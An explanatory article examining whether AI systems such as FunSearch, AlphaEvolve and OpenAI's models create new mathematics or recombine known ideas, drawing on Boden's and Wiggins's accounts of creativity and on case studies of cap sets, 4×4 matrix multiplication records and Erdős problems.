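# AI mathematics: creativity or recombination of existing knowledge

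## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence systems now settle mathematical questions that people had worked on for decades. In 2023 FunSearch, a program-writing system from Google DeepMind, improved on the best human construction for a problem in combinatorics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed eighty years earlier, and in November 2026 an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. Some people regard these results as creative work. Others regard them as recombination, which means producing something new by joining existing ideas, techniques or objects. A less charitable view is that they are pattern matching, which means reproducing or lightly adapting forms found in the training data.

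Both views have serious defenders, who often disagree about the same result. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and an AI model disproved his conjecture by finding arrangements with more such pairs than he thought possible. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the disproof "innovative" because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. In August, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the mathematician Kasra Rafi were less impressed by the disproof and several later results in Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026). They wrote that an expert in algebraic number theory who had deliberately looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, but no such expert had a reason to look. They also wrote that current systems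 search and recombine very well but build theory badly, and that "true novelty is still largely beyond their reach". In a letter included in AInauten's *Surprising AI breakthroughs raise soul-searching questions for mathematicians*, the mathematician Henry Bradford agreed, then asked what would happen to mathematics if this changed.

The two camps agree on nearly all the facts. Both accept that the number theory was already known but had not been used on this problem before. Schneier and Rafi even accept that recognising an unexpected connection is a form of creativity.

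In October the argument moved to a much larger body of work, when OpenAI released 372 results on open problems in one day. Schneier and Rafi had sorted the earlier successes into counterexamples and known techniques that experts had not thought of using. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted only 78 counterexamples (21%) in the new release, so most of the results either use known techniques in this way or fit neither category. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), wrote of "the clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers". Roman Sauer described his reaction in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). His favourite trick replaces a manifold (a space that looks flat from close up) with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long times. He found this trick, and two papers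 that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called those solutions "deeply creative", though a sceptic could cite the same passage as evidence of borrowing.

### Four claims

Someone who objects that a machine only rearranged what humans had written may be making any of four claims:

1. The machine retrieved the answer.
2. Mathematicians already knew the techniques.
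3. Mathematicians already knew the connection between the techniques, or between the techniques and the problem.
4. The machine created no new concept.

AI models certainly do sometimes retrieve known results rather than discover new ones. The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney told Scientific American that he had typed a suspiciously approachable conjecture into ChatGPT, "and then it just told me there was a reference". Finding the earlier publication proves retrieval. Ruling retrieval out is harder because the model's training data may contain the question or its answer, a problem called contamination. The answer may be in an obscure paper that uses different terminology, where checkers don't think to look.

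AI proofs usually rely on known techniques, but this is weak evidence about whether they are creative. On the unit distance result, the newsletter writer vzocca observes in *A Discovery by Accident?* that every technique predates the disproof and that the novelty lies "entirely in the synthesis". The Mathematical Association of America column *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem* agrees that the model worked with ideas mathematicians had already explored, and remarks that a graduate student who had done the same would now be "a celebrity". Most human proofs also combine known techniques. Sauer repeats the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks and apply them again and again.

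The real disputes over credit are about whether anyone already knew the connection, and settling them requires tracing the parts of a result to earlier published work. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results from a model it named Astra, and its first press release stated that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, mathematicians said that two of the most exciting results use ideas from the recent literature without citing them properly. OpenAI has since changed the wording of the press release. If the critics are right, the model still added something in those two cases, but somebody else had already worked out part of the connection.

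A new concept here means a definition or kind of object that lets people restate and solve many problems. The standard example is the group, a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that one can carry out in succession and undo. Schneier and Rafi base their case on the claim that no AI system, as of August, had developed a substantial new conceptual framework in order to solve a problem. A new concept is also the slowest of the four to check, since its value becomes clear only when other people begin to use it. Some critics go further and ask for ideas that owe nothing to earlier ones, or for concepts that grow out of bodily experience, but those demands rest on assumptions about how humans invent.

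If a machine retrieved an answer, then somebody already knew the connection, and if somebody knew the connection, the techniques were known. A proof that uses only known techniques usually contains no new concept. The reverse inferences do not hold. A critic could therefore be right that the unit distance disproof contains no new concept while a defender is right that its connection was new.

### Text, reward and scored search

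How plausible each claim is depends partly on how the systems work. A large language model, as Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, describe it, is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It divides text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given everything so far, it computes for each token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

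p(x₁ … x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1})

Training adjusts a language model's billions of numerical parameters to make the passages in a very large collection of human writing as probable as possible. To produce text, the program draws the next token, a word or part of a word, from the model's probability distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats.

If models were trained only to produce text like what people have written, the charge of pattern matching would be fairly strong. Such a model would still do more than copy, since generating text one token at a time soon produces a sentence that no one has written before. But new sentences are easy to produce and do not necessarily express new ideas.

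Developers then train the model further by reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. In mathematics, the score can come from comparing the answer with a known solution or from Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Before answering, the model also writes out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought. Rewarding a correct answer makes the steps that led to it more probable, including the kinds of false starts and corrections that textbooks leave out. After this training, the model's probabilities reflect which approaches tend to work, as well as what people tend to write.

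Franceschelli and Musolesi mainly emphasize the earlier stage. They argue that every action of a language-model system is a sample from "a probabilistic model of human language", so the system can explore an existing way of thinking, including its edges, but cannot break out of it. They allow one exception, for models that fine-tuning has pushed away from the learned human pattern. This exception is important for mathematics because rewarding a model for correct proofs, whether or not a human would have written them, pushes it in this way. How far it pushes the model is an empirical question that can't be answered from the definition of a language model.

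Scored search works differently. In *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, the philosopher Eamon Duede describes one example, FunSearch. The researchers write a skeleton program that builds a mathematical object, but leave blank the function that gives each possible piece of the object a priority. A language model that Google had tuned on computer code, not on mathematics, fills in the blank. The computer runs the completed program, and an evaluator, the only part of the system that contains any knowledge of the problem, checks whether the resulting object obeys the problem's rules and scores it by size. Programs that pass go into a database. The system then gives the model several high-scoring programs from the database and prompts it to improve on them. It repeats this cycle about a million times.

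In FunSearch, the choosing is done mostly by a short program outside the language model that can grade every candidate. This suits existence results, which a single object, such as a counterexample or a better construction, can settle. A half-finished proof has no such grade, because Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads anywhere. A model that writes a general proof therefore has to rely on its own learned probabilities to pick a promising next step, and a good choice cannot be credited to an outside scorer. Many current systems mix the two methods by running a language model in a loop, letting it execute code, and feeding the output back in.

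### Boden's three kinds and Wiggins's formal version

Most people in this debate use vocabulary from Margaret Boden (1936–2025), a British philosopher who wrote about computers and the mind. The Marginalian's *Decoding the Mystery of Intuition* quotes *The Creative Mind*, where she defines a creative person as someone who can produce things or thoughts that are "new, surprising and valuable". She thought creativity was a matter of degree, and distinguished three kinds.

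Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds unnoticed possibilities within a conceptual space, which Margaret Boden defined as a structured style of thinking with its own rules. Transformational creativity changes those rules, allowing ideas that were previously unthinkable. For example, geometers worked for two thousand years with Euclid's assumption that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point not on it. Proving a new theorem about triangles under that assumption is exploratory. In the nineteenth century, several mathematicians dropped the assumption and developed geometries without it, which was transformational.

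Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to their maker from ideas that are new to history. A schoolchild who discovers unaided that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles has had an idea that is new only in the first sense. Checking whether a language model's result is new to history requires a search of the literature. One can often ask people what they had read, but checking whether a result is new to a model requires a search of its training data, which outsiders can rarely carry out. If a model proves a result published in a journal that was not in its training data, the result is new to the model but not to history.

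Under her strict test for the deepest kind of creativity, an idea is radically original only if the rules that generate familiar ideas could not also have generated it. Otherwise it is merely novel. By this test the unit distance disproof is merely novel, because it uses ordinary points in an ordinary plane and ordinary number theory. Yet it astonished mathematicians who knew the problem well. Either surprise is a poor guide to originality, or the test leaves out something that makes an idea hard to find.

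The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins formalized Boden's scheme in 2006, and his version deals with this better. It begins with a universe *U* of all possible concepts, sensible or not. A set of rules *R* determines which of them belong to the space in question, for example which strings of symbols count as proofs in Euclid's geometry. A second set *T* determines how a searcher moves from the concepts at hand to others, and a third set *E* determines how much each concept is worth. Exploratory creativity means using *T* to reach members of the space that have high value under *E*, and transformational creativity means changing *R* or *T*. But *R* and *T* can themselves be written down, compared and altered, so they form a universe of their own, with its own search rules and standard of value. Transforming one space therefore means exploring a space of possible rules.

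On this account, the inventors of non-Euclidean geometry were searching too, among possible rules rather than within a fixed set, so "it only searched" is not by itself an objection. The part of the objection that remains is that a machine can search among rules only as well as it can evaluate them. A computer can tell in seconds whether a set of points beats the record, but it is much harder to say what makes one set of axioms or one definition better than another, and mathematicians have often needed decades to agree.

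Wiggins's scheme also distinguishes a search that fails because the space contains nothing of value from one that fails because its method, *T*, never reaches the valuable things there. The unit distance problem was a failure of the second kind. The space contained counterexamples, but most mathematicians expected the conjecture to be true and tried to prove it. Whether the model's success involved a change in *T*, and so transformation, depends on whose *T* is meant. The model searched differently from people in the field, but its own method may not have changed.

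### Why joining known parts can be hard

The word "recombination" suggests something easy, and a little arithmetic corrects the impression. Suppose mathematics had only 1,000 techniques and a certain proof needed five of them. The number of ways to choose the five is

(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 8,250,291,250,200,

or about 8 trillion. Someone who looked at one set every second would need some 260,000 years to get through them. Machines are faster, but not by enough. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of OpenAI's October results took between 1 and 20 million tokens. If a model could dismiss a bad set in 1,000 tokens, which is a few paragraphs, the larger budget would pay for 20,000 sets, or about one in 400 million. A blind trawl would almost never succeed on such terms. Whatever produced those proofs was already looking in roughly the right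 place.

Combining ideas creatively therefore depends on selection. Boden made the same point: "Combining ideas creatively is not like shaking marbles in a bag." There has to be an intelligible link between the ideas, and somebody has to see that it is worth having.

The same arithmetic also helps the sceptic's case. Suppose earlier authors have linked each of the 1,000 techniques to ten others. A chain of five linked techniques can then start with any of the 1,000 and continue in ten ways at each of four steps, which makes 10 million chains. Without the links, there are 990 trillion ordered lists of five, about 100 million times as many. So a critic who can point to published pairings has a better argument than one who can show only that each technique was published.

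The figures are invented, and real mathematics is more complicated. Five correct techniques do not make a proof until someone has adapted each to fit the next. But any competent mathematician would immediately rule out most of the 8 trillion sets. People and models both learn to do this from earlier mathematics.

### Judging the product and judging the process

The disagreement is partly about what to judge. Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish a functionalist view, which looks at the observable traits of the output, from an ontological view, which looks at the process behind it and at the maker. Judging a proof on the functionalist view requires only the proof and some knowledge of what came before. They apply this view to both the finished product and its single steps, and note that a product can be creative while every step is standard, especially when the creativity is combinational.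 That describes the unit distance disproof rather well. They grant that language-model systems have functionalist creativity in its combinational and exploratory forms. In one of their examples, from theoretical physics, GPT-5.2 simplified a series of expressions, spotted a pattern in them and proposed a general formula. They class this as induction, and deny that such systems have yet shown creative abduction, the invention of a new rule or cause that would explain a surprising fact.

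On the ontological view, AI systems lack three things. They have no intrinsic motivation, since they work on what people give them. They do not learn continually, since what a model works out in one session does not change its parameters. And they have no intentions or personality of their own. The lack of motivation seems to have little bearing on whether a proof is original, since a proof found purely for prize money is as original as one found out of love for the problem. The lack of continual learning is more serious for mathematics, because people who develop a new concept tend to spend years trying it on different problems and revising its definition.

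Duede distinguishes creative products from creative approaches, using the example of adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss paired 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives 50 pairs of 101 and a total of 5,050. A computer that adds the numbers one at a time gets the same total, but only Gauss's approach is creative. Duede notes that most accounts of creativity don't count anything as creative if it comes from guessing, luck, a random process or mechanically checking every case.

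Duede then defines disciplinary creativity as the creative application of a field's own expertise to a problem that the field values. The 1976 computer proof of the four colour theorem can meet this standard, because Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken devised the mathematical argument that reduced infinitely many maps to a finite list, and the machine only checked the list. FunSearch does not meet it, because nobody used expertise in combinatorics to find the answer, though Duede allows that its approach may well be creative in a general or an engineering sense.

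The verdict on FunSearch is convincing, but it depends on the language model having had no special training in mathematics and on the procedure taking no account of the field's methods. Neither condition holds for a model that disproves a conjecture in geometry using algebraic number theory. That disproof clearly uses the field's methods, so the question for Duede's definition becomes whether a model can count as the expert who applies them.

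Duede has since moved the argument from the maker of a proof to its reader. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, De Toffoli and Duede argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be shareable and intelligible and has to give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not done so. This seems too severe as a general judgement, since Sauer could identify his own trick in two of the October solutions within days. The standard also can't measure originality, because mathematicians may come to understand next year a proof that baffles them now, even though the proof itself hasn't changed.

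## Cap sets and matrix multiplication: searching over programs

Claims about a machine's contribution to mathematics are easiest to check when a short program can verify the result and there is a numerical record to compare it with. Two old problems, finding large cap sets and multiplying small matrices with few multiplications, meet both conditions. Google DeepMind applied language models to cap sets with FunSearch in 2023 and to matrix multiplication with FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, in 2025.

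### Cap sets and FunSearch

A cap set is a collection of points, with coordinates that are each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lie on a line. Three different points lie on a line when they sum to zero modulo 3, meaning that the total in each coordinate is divisible by 3. In two dimensions there are nine points, and the four filled circles below form a cap set.

```
○ ○ ○
● ● ○
● ● ○
```

If the bottom left point is (0, 0), the filled points are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Any fifth point completes a line with two of them. The top right point, (2, 2), completes both the diagonal through (0, 0) and (1, 1) and a line through (1, 0) and (0, 1) that wraps round the edge of the grid.

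No cap set in this grid has more than four points. Suppose one had five. Each row is a line and so holds at most two of them, so the three rows must hold two, two and one. Besides its row, three lines pass through the lone point, and together they cover the other two rows, which contain the remaining four points. Two of those four must therefore be on the same line through the lone point. That line then contains three points of the set, so the set is not a cap set.

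The problem soon becomes very hard in higher dimensions, and mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to dimension 6, where it is 112. In dimension 8, the space has 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set before FunSearch, a complicated combination of smaller cap sets, had 496.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, started from a program that builds a cap set greedily. It ranks all the points by a priority function, then adds each in turn unless it would complete a line with points already chosen. FunSearch's loop of rewriting and scoring changes only the priority function, which initially gives every point the same priority.

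Each prompt contains two earlier functions from the database, and the system favours short ones with high scores. It labels the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1, then ends the prompt with the first line of version 2 for the language model to complete. The evaluator tests the completed function in several dimensions, so it scores well only if it builds large cap sets in more than one.

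The database consists of separate "islands" of programs. Periodically, the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from a surviving island, to keep the search from settling too early on one approach.

FunSearch matched the best known sizes in dimensions 3 to 7 (9, 20, 45, 112 and 236), and in dimension 8 it found a cap set of 512 points. Most of the credit seems to belong to the scoring and the million or so repetitions rather than to the language model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model used little context about the problem, and describe it as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". They also found that the exact choice of model mattered little, as long as it had been trained on enough code.

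### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve uses the same loop as FunSearch but edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, while FunSearch changed 10 to 20 lines (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Its prompts contain earlier programs with their scores, and users can add instructions or relevant papers. Two of Google's Gemini models propose the edits: a fast one that makes many suggestions and a stronger one that occasionally makes better ones. The system needs thousands of proposals, compared with millions for FunSearch.

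A FunSearch program describes a construction, while most AlphaEvolve programs search for one. Each search program receives the best object found so far and a fixed amount of time, such as 1,000 seconds. The evaluator then scores the program by the best object it finds. One slow call to a language model can lead to a search through millions of candidates.

The best-known result concerns matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices in the schoolbook way takes 8 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that uses 7 multiplications but more additions. The saving compounds because the entries can themselves be matrices. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so Strassen's method needs 7 block multiplications of 7 multiplications each, or 49. When the method is applied repeatedly to multiply n×n matrices, the number of steps grows as n^2.807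 instead of n³. A scheme with 48 multiplications for the 4×4 case lowers the exponent to about 2.792.

The researchers gave AlphaEvolve a standard optimizer, a program that gradually adjusts the coefficients of a candidate scheme to reduce its error. The evaluator ran each rewritten optimizer from many random starting points, rounded the coefficients to whole or half numbers, and recorded the lowest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. After 15 rounds of changes, the optimizer found a scheme for complex numbers (numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1) that uses 48 multiplications.

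The changes are visible in the code. AlphaEvolve added random noise, a penalty that pushes coefficients towards whole and half numbers, and a limit on their size that rises and falls in cycles. Most of these techniques are common in training neural networks. The scheme was new, but the method that found it combined familiar techniques and applied them to a problem in algebra.

### How far a record can show novelty

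Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that beating the best known result on an established open problem is "a clear indication that the discoveries are truly new". The reasoning is sound, since a model cannot retrieve an object that nobody has found. But it depends on the record being stated correctly, and the 4×4 case shows that this cannot be assumed.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced the 48 as an improvement on Strassen's method, "previously known as the best in this setting". The last three words are important. An older trick by Shmuel Winograd, which cp4space's *Matrix multiplication update* (2022) recalls, also multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. Each entry of the product combines a row x of the first matrix with a column y of the second, and Winograd rewrote that combination as

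x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃ + x₄y₄ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) + (x₃ + y₄)(x₄ + y₃) − (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄) − (y₁y₂ + y₃y₄).

The first two products on the right are different for each of the 16 entries, which makes 32 multiplications. The bracket containing only x's is the same for a whole row, so the four rows need 8 more, and the four columns need another 8, for a total of 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman refined the trick and reduced the total to 46. So people who only want to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers have had a method with fewer multiplications than AlphaEvolve's for more than fifty years.

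Waksman's method is not a rival because it cannot be applied recursively. Multiplying out (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) gives a term y₂x₂, where the answer should contain x₂y₂. The two are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices, so the method fails when the entries are blocks. Strassen's method still works on blocks because its products keep everything from the first matrix on the left and everything from the second on the right. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some methods use fewer than 49 multiplications but do not work recursively. The count also depends on the kind of number, and in 2022 an earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, reached 47, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

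Even with these conditions in place, AlphaEvolve's scheme was probably not the first. A year earlier, Kaporin (2024), in *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations*, reported a scheme with 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices. He reduced the number of unknowns in the equations that any such scheme must satisfy, then solved them numerically. The same paper reports 32 multiplications for a 2×4 matrix times a 4×5 one, which Novikov and colleagues also list as an improvement, from 33. Kaporin checked his 4×4 scheme only to within a computer's rounding errors, which leaves some room for calling AlphaEvolve's the first exact one, but "the first improvement in 56 years" is too strong.

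AlphaEvolve did not simply retrieve Kaporin's scheme, because the two schemes are not equivalent. Schemes that look different may be the same, since inserting a matrix and its inverse between the two matrices being multiplied changes a scheme's coefficients but not the product. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, found a transformation of this kind that makes all of AlphaEvolve's coefficients rational. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, then proved that no such transformation can rid Kaporin's scheme of complex numbers.

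| Multiplications | Found by | Works for | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | Strassen, 1969 | any entries | yes |
| 48 | Winograd | entries that commute | no |
| 46 | Waksman, 1970 | entries that commute | no |
| 47 | AlphaTensor, 2022 | arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0 | yes |
| 48 | Kaporin, 2024 | complex numbers | yes |
| 48 | AlphaEvolve, 2025 | complex numbers | yes |
| 48 | Dumas and colleagues, 2025 | any arithmetic that allows halving | yes |

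The rational version also resolved a practical objection. On 2 June 2025, Davis (2025), a computer scientist at New York University, pointed out in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that one complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the new scheme might need anywhere from 50 to 144 real multiplications on real matrices. The rational scheme appeared later that month.

Since then people have improved the scheme without reducing the number of multiplications. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, give a variant in which rounding errors grow more slowly, and a catalogue kept at the University of Lille lists another from 2026 that needs fewer operations overall. Epoch AI, in *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, lists finding a scheme with 47 multiplications over the complex numbers as an unsolved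 problem. It warns that somebody might solve it with more computing power alone, without learning any mathematics.

### Fifty problems, then sixty-seven

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some gains were tiny, such as a bound that fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Others were larger, such as the edge length of the smallest known hexagon that holds a certain number of smaller ones, which fell from 4.000 to 3.942.

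The matches are the weaker evidence, since a known construction may be in the training data. AlphaEvolve started from simple or random constructions, but its score does not show whether it then discovered the known construction or recalled it. In some of these cases, the old record was probably impossible to beat.

Davis also doubted the improvements. In the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping, AlphaEvolve placed 593 spheres in 11 dimensions. The previous best was 592, and the proven upper limit is 868. The 592 comes from Mikhail Ganzhinov's 26-page paper on geometric symmetries, which covers the 11-dimensional case in one paragraph. Davis, who stresses that he is not a mathematician, expected that kind of work to be more fruitful than one extra sphere. He has a point, because although the 593 was historically new, mathematicians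 learn more from a theory that yields records in several dimensions. Davis also complained that DeepMind had published only the problems on which it had won.

A larger study answered much of that complaint. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and two colleagues, including the Fields medallist Terence Tao, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported both its successes and failures. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. It did well where a score rises smoothly as a construction gets better, and sometimes struggled elsewhere. The researchers concede that experts could probably have matched some of the improvements by traditional methods. They see the advantage in scale, since one tool handled many problems without an expert supervising each.

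They also compared language models. On one inequality, a cheap model beat the published bound for a few dollars, but on a harder problem only a stronger model found the most elaborate constructions. FunSearch had not benefited from larger models. In AlphaEvolve, the model seems to do some of the selection that FunSearch left to its evaluator.

How much people contributed is less clear. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours, on average, to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months finding constraints and scoring rules that would lead the system to valid solutions. The two accounts may be compatible, since one of Georgiev's co-authors, Adam Zsolt Wagner, had helped build AlphaEvolve and presumably knew how to state a problem for it. In both cases, people chose the scoring rules, which is part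 of the work.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same type as AlphaEvolve that matches or beats its reported results on 5 of 9 test problems.

### Objects of a kind already named

Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, objects that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search only "a space whose type is already fixed by the problem statement", meaning that they look for a kind of set or construction that somebody has already defined. AlphaEvolve's designers more or less agree, since their overview diagram leaves "What?" to the human and "How?" to the system. FunSearch could not have invented the notion of a cap set, because its evaluator had to contain that notion before the search could start. In Boden's terms, this kind of search is exploratory creativity.

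The best reply is that people sometimes learned things from the programs that were not part of the original problem. The clearest case concerns how fast cap sets grow with dimension. Pairing every point of one cap set with every point of another gives a cap set in the combined dimension, so 4 points in two dimensions yield 16 in four. Mathematicians therefore compare constructions by the n-th root of their size in dimension n, and call the upper limit of these values the capacity. The 112-point cap set in dimension 6 gives 112^(1/6) ≈ 2.196. FunSearch's record of 512 points in dimension 8 gives 512^(1/8) ≈ 2.181, so it does not raise the lower bound on the capacity.

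Better bounds come from admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets more efficiently. In 2022, one such set gave a lower bound of 2.2180. FunSearch found a recipe with 12 coordinates that raised it to 2.2184, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the program that produced it. The program weighted each coordinate according to the remainder when its position is divided by 4, and compared it with the coordinates four and eight places earlier, so the 12 coordinates fell into four groups of three. The researchers checked that rotating the three coordinates within any group left the whole set unchanged, a symmetry the search had not been told to look for. They then had FunSearch look only for sets with symmetries of this kind, which made the search space much smaller and allowed more coordinates. This produced bounds of 2.2194 and finally 2.2202, the largest improvement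 in 20 years, although the proved upper bound is still far higher, at 2.756.

FunSearch found the example, and people then wrote the definition. Rotational symmetry is an old idea, but the finding that this particular symmetry helps with this problem was new. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that FunSearch found it because the system favours short programs, symmetric objects have short descriptions, and a model trained on human code tends to write code as humans do. So the discovery owes something to human programming habits, which fits the view that the system recombines what people have written. The discovery also shows that recombination can expose structure that specialists had missed.

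FunSearch's work on bin packing is a smaller example. The task is to put items into as few bins as possible, placing each one as it arrives. The usual rule puts an item in the bin where it leaves the least space. FunSearch's rules do this only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise choose a roomier bin, which avoids small gaps that nothing will fill. On one large simulated set, this cut the number of bins used in excess of a theoretical minimum from 3.79% to 0.03%. A person can state the idea in a sentence and use it without the program.

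In the later study, AI systems also did some of the work of reading the programs. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for programs that work for every size of a problem, and scored them on a range of sizes. For the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks for small sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction. Google's reasoning system Deep Think then proved the construction correct and derived a formula for its size, and a third system, AlphaProof, formalized the proof in Lean. Two other constructions, for related problems, each led Tao to write a paper.

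Gangloff's objection also applies less neatly to AlphaEvolve than to FunSearch, because a problem statement specifies what to find but not how to search for it, and AlphaEvolve rewrites the search program. In Wiggins's scheme, this changes *T*, the searcher's method, and so counts as transformational, though that label seems generous for an optimizer improved with standard techniques.

Gangloff calls his view a bet, which he would lose if a system proposed a new category of object whose consequences later justified it. The symmetric admissible sets come closest to meeting that condition, but the researchers, not FunSearch, turned a pattern in the code into a category.

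## Erdős problems: new, already published, or solved by familiar means

Anyone can check whether a new cap set is larger than any known one by looking up the current largest. Most open questions in mathematics ask for a proof instead, so someone has to find out whether an answer already exists. The fullest public record of such checks concerns the problems of Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions, many of them in number theory and combinatorics. He often offered cash prizes for solutions, from $10 for minor questions to thousands of dollars for important ones.

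### What "open" means

Erdős scattered his questions across more than 1,000 papers and in letters to colleagues. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts that Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them in an online list for his own use in early 2023. Each problem has a number and a page with its history. Where Erdős was unclear, Bloom chose the most sensible reading. In August 2025 he began letting visitors comment, and a community of professionals and amateurs formed around the site.

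Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* charts the underlying database, which Bloom maintains with Terence Tao. The database held 1,221 problems on 17 October 2026.

| Status | Problems | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 336 | the conjecture is true |
| Disproved | 139 | the conjecture is false |
| Otherwise solved | 101 | the question had some other kind of answer |
| Open | 593 | no finite computation could settle it |
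| Falsifiable | 25 | open, but one counterexample would disprove it |
| Verifiable | 7 | open, but one example would prove it |
| Decidable | 8 | only a finite computation remains |
| Limited by the axioms | 12 | the usual axioms cannot prove it, cannot disprove it, or can do neither |

On the site, Bloom warns that the open status reflects "the current belief of the owner of this website" and that there may be literature he does not know about. Solutions can go unnoticed because few people work on the minor problems, and a solution to one is rarely worth a journal article. Someone may also have proved the answer while working on something else, without knowing that Erdős had asked. The "open" label therefore covers both problems that experts have attacked for decades and problems that nobody has tried. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems moved from open to solved, and some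 of the solutions were already years old.

### October 2025: ten solutions from the library

ChatGPT simply gave Mehtaab Sawhney a reference to an existing solution of Erdős problem #339. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math*, he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

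eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Sellke announced GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers that he personally did not know about. According to The Decoder, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also criticized the announcement, and Weil deleted his post.

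The model had retrieved the answers, the first of the four claims a critic can make. The retrieval was still useful. One of the papers was in German, and Bloom said in The Star's *Does AI create new ideas, or just repeat old ones* that he would never have found it on his own.

Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who has no advanced training in mathematics, had been giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto posted its proof for #333 and described it as the first time a language model had resolved an unsolved Erdős problem with full autonomy. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. This mistake was more instructive than October's because the model had produced a proof rather than references, and nothing in the proof showed that an older one existed. Barreto admitted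 that he had now fallen for this twice, and asked the site's members to search the literature more carefully.

### January 2026: a new result by known methods

By 4 January Barreto and Price had a proof for #728, a question about when certain whole numbers divide others, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. GPT-5.2 Pro produced the argument, and Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic, checked it in Lean. Press reports instead credited Aristotle with the proof, with help from GPT-5.2 Pro.

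The two men also contributed by steering the model in a new direction when its first proof did not quite do what they wanted, and by wording their prompts to make the problem seem easier. They had learned that GPT-5.2 made little headway if they told it that nobody knew the answer.

In The Star, Tao compared the system to "a really clever student who has memorised everything for the test" but doesn't deeply understand the subject. He said it had so much background knowledge that "it can fake actual understanding". He noted that the solution used widely known methods, and that mathematicians had agreed on what the problem was asking only in the previous month or so, which might explain why nobody had properly addressed it before.

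Bloom was more generous. He did not think the solution was high-level research, but he was impressed that AI could do research of any level, and he would have told a graduate student with the same solution to submit it to a journal. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, objected in Scientific American to calling such models "just a search engine", because one had pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on. But Bloom said he had seen no evidence of AI generating ideas that humans couldn't, and would be surprised to see it soon.

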